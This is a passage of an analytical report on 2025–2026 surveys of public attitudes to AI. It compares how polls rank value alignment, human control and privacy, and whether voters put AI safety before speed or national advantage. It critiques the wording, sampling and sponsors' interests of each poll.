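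Together, these studies suggest that people agree less as questions become more specific. Many people want AI to be truthful and avoid harm, and few oppose these goals outright. They disagree more about what counts as truth, when a chatbot should moralise and which political biases need correcting. Pollsters who ask only a single question about "human values" will miss most of this disagreement. They could learn more by naming a value and describing a situation in which following it would upset some people.

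### Why these ratings don't rank alignment against privacy

The four criteria that Germans and Americans rated did not include privacy or cyber security, so the high ratings for accuracy and safety do not show whether people rank these above privacy or cyber security.

A choice experiment that included privacy produced a different order. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 829 people in the United States, Germany, China and Australia to imagine using AI for medical treatment, a bank loan or education. Participants chose between two systems eleven times, and each system had four features drawn at random from eleven ethical principles. Privacy, fairness and transparency were the most popular, while sustainability and solidarity were among the least. Avoiding harm, the principle closest to safety, was not in the top three, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's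 respondents had rated safety above bias mitigation in both Germany and the United States.

The eleven principles didn't include value alignment, so this experiment can't show how it ranks against privacy either. Preferences also varied by country and situation. The largest group of participants, 47%, showed no particular preference except for responsibility, meaning that somebody answers for what the system does. Privacy's high ranking must therefore come largely from the other 53%.

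In the PRISM answers, by contrast, only 30 of 1,500 people asked for privacy. The survey had asked them to describe a language model's character and behaviour, which gave them little reason to think about who stores their data. Taken alone, the choice experiment would suggest that privacy is one of the public's main concerns about AI, while the open answers would suggest that hardly anyone cares about it.

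## What Americans pick from lists of AI priorities

Pollsters almost always put privacy on their lists of AI problems and rarely include value alignment, so a high rank for privacy may be weak evidence of how people would choose between the two. Several American surveys from late 2025 and 2026 allow a better comparison because they listed both privacy and something close to alignment, such as keeping humans in charge of AI. The gap between that item and privacy ranges from large to almost nothing, depending on how the question was worded and what respondents were asked to do.

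### Government action in Anthropic's survey

Anthropic (2026), which develops the chatbot Claude, commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. YouGov interviewed members of its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. According to Anthropic, respondents most wanted government action on privacy (56%), child safety (52%) and liability for harm (49%).

Respondents said how heavily the government should be involved in each of eight areas, rather than picking priorities from a list, so they could ask for a strong role in all eight or in none. The percentages appear to count everyone who wanted more than a minimal role. With so many respondents, the margin of error is only 0.6 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain privacy's 4-point lead over child safety.

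Anthropic's announcement discusses these three areas and national security, none of which is close to value alignment. Liability came third with 49%, so any item on the safety of AI systems among the four lower-ranked areas must have been at least 7 points behind privacy. If Anthropic offered no such item, the results can't show how much the public would have supported it.

People may also consider a problem important without wanting the government involved. Someone may think alignment is vital but expect engineers to solve it, whereas governments already make laws on privacy and child protection. Respondents didn't have much confidence in government either, as only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI.

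Anthropic did limit people's choices in another question, which asked them to pick the three things that would best ensure AI is developed in humanity's interest. Holding AI companies legally liable for harm came first with 47%, followed by putting safety before growth (44%), independent watchdogs with real power (29%) and slowing development for safety (27%). The results do not rank safety against privacy, because these answers are all ways of governing AI, and privacy is something they might protect.

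A list of twenty possible harms gives a better comparison. Respondents marked each harm that concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale, and Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried. Job loss came first (64%), followed by cognitive dependency, or people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%), and misinformation (52%). Surveillance was in the top five, although fewer than half of respondents worried about it. A rogue AI that destroys civilisation came last (27%), according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*.

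This list provides the strongest evidence in these surveys that Americans worry more about privacy than about misaligned AI. But the rogue AI item described the most extreme outcome, so someone who expects AI systems to ignore their users' wishes in smaller ways might well have left it unmarked. In 2018, too, respondents rated the item about mass death lowest in importance of the thirteen.

Anthropic has an interest in some of these results because it has proposed mandatory independent safety testing and a government power to block dangerous systems, and has urged political candidates to put forward measures against AI risks. The finding that 71% of Americans want the government involved in AI supports this campaign. Other findings are less convenient for the company: only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, the most popular measure would make firms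 like Anthropic pay for the harm they cause, and rogue AI ranked low although Anthropic warns of catastrophic risks. Anthropic therefore doesn't seem to have published only flattering results, but it did choose the eight areas and the twenty harms.

### Just Capital's ranking

Just Capital, an American organisation that ranks companies on how responsibly they do business, surveyed 2,012 adults online between 12 and 16 March 2026. It used best-worst scaling, so respondents could not call every issue important. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* reports that the three highest priorities were preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data and privacy.

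Harm prevention ranked first. The order of the other two is less certain, because a newsletter reproduced with Just Capital's *National AI Monitor* mentions privacy before human control. A ranking also doesn't show how much more weight one item had than the next. But privacy ranked second at best, and an item close to alignment ranked directly above or below it.

Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) lists fourteen issues that came out of its polling on responsible AI. Respondents in March ranked the use of AI for advances in health, education and engineering above concerns about workforce disruption and the environment. In Anthropic's survey, by contrast, job loss was the most common fear, but people can fear losing jobs to AI and still give higher priority to medical advances.

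Keeping humans in charge is the issue closest to value alignment, although a system under human control can still serve a bad purpose. The item also doesn't specify which humans should be in charge, so a respondent could have been thinking of a doctor checking a diagnosis or a government able to shut down a dangerous system.

The top item partly overlaps with alignment too, since it could cover chatbots that deceive their own users. It apparently also covers criminals who use AI, because the newsletter gives bank scams as an example of AI deception. The newsletter describes the priority as preventing harm and deception "especially for vulnerable populations". If respondents read similar wording, concern for children and the elderly may have helped the item rank first.

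The organisation made a more direct comparison in an online survey of 1,000 adults on 18 August 2026. Of those surveyed, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development, and the organisation reports which concern these supporters most wanted companies to address in the meantime.

| Main concern of people who supported a pause | Share |
|---|---|
| Data privacy and security | 21% |
| AI safety, the risk of losing control, or AI causing harm | 20% |
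| Accuracy and reliability | 16% |
| Job loss and economic displacement | 10% |
| Society relying too much on AI | 10% |
| No specific concern | 23% |

Privacy and safety were effectively tied among the roughly 720 people who supported a pause. Privacy led by about seven people, or 1 percentage point, and even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error for the gap would be about 5 points. Both categories combine several concerns, so neither had an obvious advantage from being broader. The results exclude people who opposed a pause or were unsure, and their concerns may differ. The pause was also meant to allow more careful evaluation of each new model, which may have made respondents think of safety.

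Just Capital sells a service that shows companies how their published policies compare with the public's expectations, and a large gap makes the service more attractive. In its August review of 1,002 companies, 23% had a policy or set of principles that mentioned protecting personal data, 14% mentioned human oversight and 10% addressed harm, deception or manipulation. A ranking that puts harm prevention first therefore makes nearly all companies look deficient. Just Capital's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with claims about how badly companies are failing the public, but it has no obvious commercial reason to prefer human control to privacy.

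### Fathom's twenty principles

Fathom, an American non-profit that wants to design new ways of governing AI, used three kinds of question in a survey in spring 2026. Respondents first rated twenty principles for a good future with AI, then considered some of them with a drawback attached, and finally chose between pairs of principles that might conflict.

Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that in the first part, 90% called child safety "very important". Accountability for harm caused by AI came next, followed by verifiable standards and AI that supports human reasoning instead of replacing it. The article gives no figure for privacy, so its results can't show how privacy ranks. Value alignment isn't named among the leading principles. Verifiable standards come closest, because inspectors could use them to check whether a system behaves as it should, but a standard could just as well concern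 data storage.

Support remained high when Fathom mentioned drawbacks. Accountability had 87% support "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and trust and verification had 86% even if they slowed innovation. These figures are for total importance, which presumably includes people who called a principle "somewhat important", so they shouldn't be compared with the 90% for child safety. Liability risks also fall mainly on companies, and respondents might have been less supportive of accountability if the question had mentioned higher prices for the AI services they use.

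Nearly everybody considered child safety very important, but Fathom found the public split between requiring checks before an AI product is launched and allowing faster release with continued monitoring. A high rating for a goal may therefore reveal little about how much delay people think it justifies.

Fathom also touched on whose values AI should follow. In its survey, 43% of respondents considered community input in AI decisions very important, one of the lowest figures for any item. When they had to choose, 53% preferred shared decision-making and 35% preferred leaving the decisions to companies. Most people apparently don't want companies to decide alone, but they care less about taking part than about being able to hold someone responsible when AI causes harm.

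Philanthropists fund Fathom, which accepts no donations from corporations, including AI companies, but Fathom also advocates a policy. In its report, it recommends giving independent experts a meaningful role in AI oversight and emphasises that 71% of respondents trusted such experts, compared with 61% for technology companies and 37% for elected officials. Fathom's support for expert oversight doesn't explain why child safety came first, but it may have influenced which twenty principles Fathom tested and which results it highlighted.

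### How a list's contents change the ranking

A Fox News poll from April 2026 did not include alignment on its list. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63% of registered voters thought AI mostly hurts people's privacy and 13% thought it helps. Between 17 and 20 April, the poll surveyed 1,001 people selected at random from a national voter file. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm directed it together, which makes a partisan slant less likely.

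| Area | AI hurts | AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| People's privacy | 63% | 13% |
| Job creation in the US | 56% | 21% |
| National economy | 42% | 27% |
| People's daily lives | 38% | 33% |
| US competitiveness | 32% | 38% |
| Respondent's own life | 30% | 26% |

Privacy had by far the worst result in the table, but no item there resembles alignment, so the poll can't show that voters consider alignment less of a problem than privacy. The question was also about AI's effects, not about priorities.

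Privacy could not come first in Just Capital's quarterly surveys because it wasn't listed as a separate issue. The surveys ask people to rate their concern about several broad issues from 1 to 10. In January 2026, 47% of the public gave one of the top three scores to safety and security, 43% to social stability, 36% to environmental harm and 27% to the United States falling behind in the global AI race. Just Capital's *AI Safety Outranks Competitiveness as Top Concern* reports that safety was again ahead of competitiveness in July. Some people who worried about stolen data probably gave a high score to safety and security, which Just Capital defined as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences.

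The same quarterly surveys also show how adding items to a list can affect the ranking of an alignment-like concern. Respondents rank a list of AI safety risks, and the published figure for each risk is the share who put it first or second. The first survey, in autumn 2025, included loss of control (Just Capital, 2025). The January 2026 survey added inaccurate outputs, data security breaches, erosion of human oversight and poor data governance. Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that loss of control then fell notably in the ranking, perhaps because people had become more realistic about near-term risks.

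The longer list could have caused such a fall without anyone changing their mind. Each person picks a top two, so the shares add up to 200%. The average share is therefore 40% on a list of five risks and 22% on a list of nine. A longer list can also change the order if similar items divide support. Suppose that 30 people in 100 mainly fear losing control of AI and 20 mainly fear inaccurate answers. If the 30 split evenly between "loss of control" and "erosion of human oversight", each gets 15 and ranks below inaccurate answers, even though losing control is still the most common fear.

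Just Capital also changed its sample in January, leaving out people who neither use AI nor care about it, about 28% of the original population. These people may have worried more about loss of control than others did. It is impossible to tell from the published rankings how much the sample, the list and a real change in opinion each affected the results. By April, concern about both data breaches and loss of control had increased, although both still ranked below misinformation and malicious use, according to Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026).

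### Answers without a list

YouGov avoided the problem of choosing which items to list by asking open-ended questions. Between 15 and 30 April 2026, an AI interviewer held 1,184 conversations with members of YouGov's American panel. It asked what they would want to say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, then adapted its questions to their answers, asking at most twelve.

YouGov sorted the interviews into thirteen themes. Everyday use of AI came up in 63% of them, corporate responsibility in 32%, work in 29%, privacy, data and surveillance in 21%, and long-term existential risk in 20%. The one-point gap between the last two is too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. The existential risk theme is close to alignment because it includes advanced AI that escapes or undermines human control, but it also covers AI as a weapon and changes in who holds power.

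The interviews may understate interest in alignment because YouGov counted the need for humans to keep ultimate authority as a separate theme from existential risk. Combining the two themes would add anyone who raised human authority without mentioning existential risk. People also don't always separate these concerns from privacy. In the same answer, one man said he wanted to delete his data easily and to choose when an AI system should make suggestions and when it should act.

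People who raised existential risk mentioned it almost six times each on average, for a total of 1,383 mentions. It also had the most negative tone of the thirteen themes, with a sentiment score of 2.5 out of 10, compared with 3.2 for privacy. The number of mentions partly depends on the interviewer, which may have kept asking about a subject once somebody brought it up.

These percentages don't describe the American public, because the participants chose to chat with an AI system and YouGov does not present them as representative. People who worry most about their data may have been more likely to decline, which would make privacy seem less important to the public than it is. YouGov also uses the article to advertise the interviewing technology it sells, so it had a reason to make the conversations look insightful, though not to favour one theme over another.

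Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used a similar method, with an AI interviewer talking to Claude users in 159 countries. Anthropic reports that job loss and cognitive dependency were also among the main fears of this group. Because all the participants already used Claude, they represent the American public even less well than YouGov's volunteers do.

The following table compares the closest item to alignment in each survey with the item on privacy.

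| Survey | Task | Closest to alignment | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Mark and rate twenty harms | Rogue AI destroys civilisation: 27%, last | Surveillance: among the top five |
| Just Capital, March 2026 | Best-worst scaling | Keeping humans in charge: second or third | Personal data and privacy: second or third |
| Fathom, spring 2026 | Rate twenty principles | Verifiable standards: third | No figure in the article |
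| Fox News, April 2026 | Say whether AI helps or hurts | Not offered | 63% say AI hurts it |
| YouGov, April 2026 | Talk freely with an AI interviewer | Long-term existential risk: 20% | Privacy, data and surveillance: 21% |
| Just Capital, August 2026 | Main concern during a pause | Safety, loss of control or harm: 20% | Data privacy and security: 21% |

### Why privacy leads

Privacy's apparent lead over alignment seems to come mostly from which options the lists included and how they were worded. When pollsters offered a moderately worded equivalent of alignment, or let people raise their own concerns, the results for the two were close. The large gap in Anthropic's survey came from an item about the end of civilisation. Alignment was not an option in the Fox News poll, and perhaps not in Anthropic's question about government action.

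Privacy also ranks above other problems that pollsters list just as regularly, so its place on the list can't explain the difference. In the Fox News poll, 7 points more voters thought AI hurts privacy than thought it hurts job creation, which was on the same list. About a fifth of YouGov's participants mentioned privacy without seeing a list, so the concern isn't merely a product of questionnaires.

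The surveys offer little evidence that people prioritize privacy because they have lost some of their own. Twice as many Fox News respondents said that AI hurts privacy as said it hurts their own lives. In Anthropic's survey, the 2,717 people who used AI every day both at work and at home wanted almost the same government involvement across the eight areas as everyone else. They presumably give AI companies more personal data than most people do, so they should have wanted more action on privacy if exposure to AI were the main cause. But heavy users also tend to worry less about AI in general, which could have cancelled out such an effect.

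Just Capital's monitor shows a similar pattern. In a survey from 30 September to 2 October 2026, 1,010 adults described how AI affects them and why. In the published summary, the main reasons for negative experiences were environmental damage, distrust and job loss. Privacy came up, but from a woman who was satisfied with AI as a customer and wanted companies to handle her data responsibly. A better test would compare people whose data had been stolen with similar people whose data had never been stolen.

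Familiarity is a more plausible reason than personal loss. People know what data theft is even if it hasn't happened to them, and they can easily imagine how AI might make it worse. Anthropic points out that the most common fears in its survey all have a precedent in an earlier technology, such as automation for job loss and social media for misinformation. Surveillance has many precedents too, but hardly anyone has dealt with a powerful machine that pursues the wrong goal. This explanation also fits the 2018 survey, in which privacy ranked above alignment mainly because people thought privacy problems were more likely to occur.

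There is less evidence that people simply value privacy more. When Just Capital's respondents had to choose in March 2026, they put harm prevention first and ranked human control about as high as privacy. Even a high rank might not show how much privacy matters to people in practice. *Potential for Harm and Privacy Are Top AI Ethics Concerns* (Menicucci and Cipriani, 2026) found in a representative British survey that support for an abstract ethical principle did not predict how people judged a scenario on the same theme. Someone who ranks privacy first may still approve of a medical AI system that needs their complete health records.

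## Whether voters put safety before speed and national advantage

People who want safe AI may be unwilling to wait longer for new technology or to let China get ahead. Pollsters can test this by asking people to choose between safety and these other goals. In 2025 Gallup asked American adults whether the government should prioritize maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI capabilities develop more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer such rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats 88% chose the rules, compared with 79% of Republicans and independents.

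Each option in Gallup's question comes with a drawback, which is fairer than asking about safety alone, but the wording still favours the rules a little. People may assume that the rules they are asked to "maintain" already protect them. The drawback of slower development is also vague, because the question doesn't say how long the delay would be or mention benefits that might arrive late, such as a cure. Gallup's partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that promotes American leadership in technology, so it had no obvious reason to slant the question towards slower development.

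Among people who chose the rules, 30% trusted AI somewhat or fully to make fair decisions, compared with 56% of those who chose speed. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, reports that trust is still low and that optimism about jobs and the economy is lower than a year before. Support for the rules is therefore unlikely to have collapsed since 2025.

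### Losing the lead to China

In the 2025 survey, 79% of Americans also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If this figure and the 80% support for rules both cover all respondents, at least 59% must have held both views (80 + 79 − 100). The question about rules didn't mention other countries, so respondents didn't have to choose between the two.

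The polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026. According to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though they were more opposed than Democrats and independents. Swartz gives neither percentages nor the full question, so the size of the majority is unclear. The word "potentially" also makes the trade-off easier to accept, since a voter could choose stricter rules and still hope that America would stay ahead.

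Change Research had asked 2,299 registered voters a similar question in March 2025, about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally. Majorities in every party group supported the rules. For 2026, Swartz claims only a plurality among Republicans. Republicans may have become less willing to give up competitiveness for safety, or they may mind losing to China more than weakening American companies. The wording changed between the surveys, so the results don't show which explanation is right. In a third survey, of 1,741 registered voters in February 2026, 70% expected AI to change their lives at least somewhat within five years, and 43% of that group expected a change for the worse. That is about 30% of all voters surveyed, compared with about 18% who expected a change for the better.

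Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that only 12% of Americans considered the United States more advanced in AI than China, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% saw the two as equal and 33% weren't sure. Someone who believes that China already leads gives up very little by agreeing to risk America's lead. A majority for stricter rules may therefore include many people who thought the United States was already behind.

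Pew's survey of 3,488 adults, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026, also asked how important it is for the United States to lead the world in developing AI.

| Group | Extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 34% | 22% |
| Republicans | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Democrats | 34% | 35% | 29% |
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
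| Ages 65 and over | 56% | 30% | 11% |

The first two columns add up to 77% who thought leadership at least somewhat important, almost the same as Gallup's 79%. But fewer than half considered it very important, which makes Change Research's result more believable, because a majority can accept a risk to something it likes but doesn't regard as vital. Pew's 20-point gap between the parties also fits Republicans' greater reluctance in April.

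In the conference paper *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, tested this differently by having the same people rate safety and national leadership on the same scale. In March and April 2025, 2,000 American adults rated how important American leadership in AI is, and how important it is for a responsible entity to monitor the most capable AI systems for safety and oversee them. The question defined these as systems "that rival or exceed human levels of capability".

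| Rating on a ten-point scale | Monitoring the most capable AI | American leadership in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 37% |
| 6 or higher | 78% | 72% |

Monitoring's 11-point lead at the top of the scale is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 2,000. But at least half of the respondents must have given both goals a 6 or higher, and neither question mentioned a downside. Monitoring doesn't necessarily slow anyone down, so people could rate it highly without thinking they were giving anything up.

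The RAND researchers also asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. They then estimated how each person's ratings affected the odds of picking a particular answer instead of "none of the above". Each extra point for national leadership multiplied the odds of choosing "no oversight necessary" by about 1.31 (e^0.267), the US government by 1.26 (e^0.231) and a public-private partnership by 1.28 (e^0.250). People who valued leadership were therefore more likely to choose any definite answer, not mainly "no oversight necessary", so they don't seem to have regarded oversight as an obstacle to leadership.

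### The AI Policy Institute's forced choices

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 through opt-in online panels, asking them to choose between specific policies. AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) claims that most policy questions were forced choices that paired each option with its strongest objection. The full question wording in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) doesn't support that claim for the survey's most prominent result.

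That result came from a choice between "no regulation" and "regulatory guardrails". Under no regulation, users would be solely responsible for illegal activity and AI model producers would face no additional rules. Under guardrails, companies would have to take safety and security measures against extreme risks, including the use of AI to create bioweapons and AI "evading human control". Respondents preferred guardrails by 78% to 8%, with 82% of Democrats, 77% of Republicans and 74% of independents in favour.

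The question mentions two frightening dangers but no drawback of guardrails and no benefit of leaving companies alone. A supporter of light regulation would have mentioned faster medical research, cheaper products or competition with China. If respondents saw the questions in their published order, they had already read two references to AI and bioweapons and a statement that there is a "serious risk" of losing control of AI.

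Other questions in the survey did mention drawbacks of the safety option. The table lists those drawbacks and how voters answered after reading them.

| Safety option and alternative | Drawback mentioned | For | Against | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | None | 78% | 8% | 82% | 77% |
| Required or voluntary review of advanced models | None | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% |
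| More safety review or more help for companies to develop AI quickly | The argument for staying ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% | 74% | 62% |
| Formal safety review or light-touch oversight | Red tape and slower innovation | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release, support or oppose | Slower innovation and too much government control | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% |
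| Government safety testing, support or oppose | Government influence and slower American development | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% |
| Shared international standards, support or oppose | Foreign influence, slower progress and China continuing without restrictions | 55% | 26% | 55% | 49% |

More voters chose safety than the alternative on every question, and support stayed close to 70% on three of the questions that mentioned slower development or foreign competition. These figures are better evidence than the 78%, because voters at least read the case against safety measures. Stated drawbacks don't explain all the differences in support, though. The question on required review mentioned no drawback, yet only 65% of voters supported it, perhaps because the alternative was voluntary review, which is more reasonable than no regulation at all.

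Support was lowest, at 55%, when the objection described China developing AI without restrictions. That question was also about working with other countries, which divides the parties for reasons unrelated to AI. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 58% of Democrats but only 30% of Republicans wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies. The 55% therefore can't be taken as the share who would accept falling behind China for the sake of safety.

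In one AIPI question, voters chose the more important of two goals for AI policy. Keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining its strategic advantage got 71%, and giving developers the freedom to innovate got 17%. Voters didn't have to choose between national advantage and safety review, so they could pick national advantage here and safety review in other questions without contradicting themselves.

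AIPI also asked voters about a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which would give up far more progress than a safety review. Voters preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%, but they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Most would apparently accept a ban if the only alternative were no regulation, but few want one if they can have safety with less loss of progress. AIPI similarly interprets the results as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition.

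The institute calls partisan differences "negligible" and says the widest gap is 11 points, on export controls. But in its own figures, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose a ban over no regulation, a gap of 17 points. The reported margin of error of 4.2 points implies that the weighted sample is only as precise as a random sample of about 540 people, which gives a margin of up to 10 points for a gap between the two parties. The 5-point gap on guardrails could easily be due to chance, but the gap on the ban almost certainly isn't.

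AIPI uses such results to press for regulation. Its *New Polling*, for example, reports that voters in states with competitive Senate races prefer guardrails to no regulation by 81% to 6%. AIPI defends its methods by pointing to a 2023 exercise in which YouGov repeated some of its questions and got similar answers. That is reassuring about the panel, but YouGov used the same wording, so any slant in the questions would have affected both surveys equally.

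A 2025 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presented the case against regulation more fully than AIPI's polls did. It asked 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August about proposals before Congress. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still supported all five proposals for regulating AI domestically. One-sided wording is therefore probably not the only reason for AIPI's majorities, although it may well have made them larger.

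### What voters may have meant by safety

These questions are clearer about what voters would give up than about what they would gain, because "safety" can mean that an AI system behaves as people intend, that criminals can't misuse it, or that it doesn't leak personal data. Only the first is close to value alignment, since a system that helps a criminal may be doing exactly what its user intends.

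Gallup combined AI safety with data security in one item and did not ask which rules people wanted to keep. If half of the 80% cared only about their data and the other half only about how AI behaves, neither goal would have had majority support on its own. Data security may account for much of the support, given how highly privacy ranks on other lists. Swartz also describes voters as favouring "safety and data security", so the same uncertainty affects his broader conclusion.

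AIPI's questions about testing and review were mostly about misuse, such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. The guardrails option combined bioweapons with AI evading human control, so it doesn't measure support for alignment alone either.

Three AIPI statements dealt with control more directly. Of the voters surveyed, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 84% agreed that losing control is a serious risk that Congress should address. On the most relevant statement, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it, including 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. That statement implies a delay, possibly a very long one, but its wording left out what people would miss in the meantime. The format also encouraged agreement. Even a reliable off switch is not the same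 as alignment, because people need one most when a system isn't doing what they want.

The Maryland briefing came closer to describing misalignment. Its list of existing problems with AI included programs that had violated regulations "though they were not instructed to do so" (Program for Public Consultation, 2025). The list also included incorrect information, flawed decisions and unintentional bias, so support for the resulting proposals can't be attributed to concern about such violations alone.

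Based on these polls, most Americans would probably accept somewhat slower AI development in return for a package of protections that includes human control. The polls don't show how many would still do so for alignment alone.

### AI safety as a voting issue

People who choose safety in a poll don't have to weigh AI against every other issue, as they would in an election. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue.

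In these figures, voters who expected AI to end humanity were evidently not much more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue. About 2% of all voters both considered extinction likely and named AI, which is roughly one in fourteen of those who considered it likely. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen named AI. Both estimates are rough because of rounding.

Jain, who directs political data at the magazine *The Argument*, thinks voters treat the danger as theoretical because they don't see it in their own lives. He compares the issue to abortion in 2022. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was already unpopular, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. A serious AI accident could have a similar effect. In a June AIPI poll, 74% of voters said AI would become more important politically, and 15% said less important.

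AI safety had not become a leading issue by the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Polls also put health care above AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the war with Iran as the leading priorities in Gallup's polling.

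Voters gave similar answers on election day. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

A low rank means that a politician who ignores the 80% in Gallup's survey may lose few votes. Voters could still have been sincere when they chose safety over speed, because someone can want strict AI rules and still vote on grocery prices, especially if both candidates promise such rules or neither mentions them.

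Many voters did care about one AI issue, the construction of data centers, which house the computers AI companies need. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, and that large majorities opposed having one in their community. People may object to a data center near their home regardless of what its computers do, so this was not simply a vote for AI safety. But AIPI's June survey suggests the two are partly connected. Support for banning local data centers was 57% when the alternative was a data center with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative came with guardrails, which included job protections as well as safety requirements.

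Even opposition to data centers had a limited effect on how people voted. Most voters who opposed them backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed them and still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

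## How much people worry about AI acting against human wishes

Fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports this finding from an online survey of 5,154 adults conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Such questions are an easy way to measure whether people trust AI to act as they would wish, because respondents don't need to know the term "value alignment".

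Between 45% and 54% of respondents wanted no AI involved in decisions such as hiring and parole, depending on the decision. Another 34% would let AI help with hiring, and 26% with parole, as long as a person made the final decision. The answers on parole add up to less than 90% (26 + 54 + fewer than 10), so more than a tenth of respondents presumably had no firm opinion.

The participants were volunteers from an online panel, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But if most people favoured unsupervised AI decisions, the sample would have to be extremely unrepresentative to show otherwise.

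Half of all respondents said they were worried about AI, and those who use it every day were hardly less worried, at 48%. Although 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, respondents on average judged only 48% of twelve statements about it correctly, about what guessing would achieve if everyone had to answer. Most were probably expressing a principle about who should decide, rather than assessing how well an AI system would handle a parole case.

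### Why human oversight differs from alignment

Oversight means that a person can check, correct or overrule a machine, while alignment concerns what the machine does in the first place. Suppose a bank's AI system assesses loans in a way its customers consider fair, but nobody can overrule it. The system is aligned, but a customer whose application fails may still want to speak to somebody who can explain the decision and change it. Human control doesn't guarantee good values either, since a loan officer with the final say could turn people down because of their accents.

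The goals of giving AI human values and keeping it under human control can also conflict. An AI assistant that refuses to write a scam letter acts on values most people share but disobeys its user. Someone who wants humans to stay in command at all times would have to object to that refusal.

The Rutgers survey contains some evidence that people treat trust and control as separate matters. In the survey, 46% of adults expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest, which is close to believing that AI is aligned with society's values. Fewer than 10% would let AI make any of the five decisions alone, so at least 36% had this confidence but still rejected an unsupervised AI decision on, for example, parole.

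However, that confidence may reflect politics more than AI itself. Between late 2024 and August 2026, it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Changes in AI are unlikely to explain why the two parties moved in opposite directions by almost the same amount. More likely, the answers partly reflect feelings about the government or the companies behind AI. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation.

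A question about medical scans more clearly separates how well AI performs from whether people want a human involved. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans who should read their scans if AI were proven more accurate than a person. Of those asked, 81% preferred a combination of AI and a human, 14% a human alone and 3% AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees this as a lack of trust in AI. But many respondents may have wanted a second opinion, since two readers may catch mistakes that one would miss and the question mentioned no extra cost or delay from using both.

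Demand for human oversight is very strong, but it is weak evidence of demand for alignment. People may insist on oversight because they doubt the machine's values, expect errors, or want somebody to hold responsible. Researchers could distinguish these reasons by describing a system that always follows the respondent's values and asking whether a human should still make the final decision.

### Loss of control compared with other worries

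Pollsters often don't ask about human control of AI. In 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans how they expected AI to affect thirteen areas of life over ten years, and none of the thirteen was human control or anything close to alignment. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys from a probability-based panel, one of 1,330 adults in February and March and one of 1,320 in June and July. Most participants (1,241) took both.

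People were most likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security (69%), followed by children's safety online (61%), jobs (58%) and the accuracy of online news (51%). The 8-point gap between privacy and child safety is too large to be due to chance, but the surveys can't show whether people would have ranked loss of control above or below privacy.

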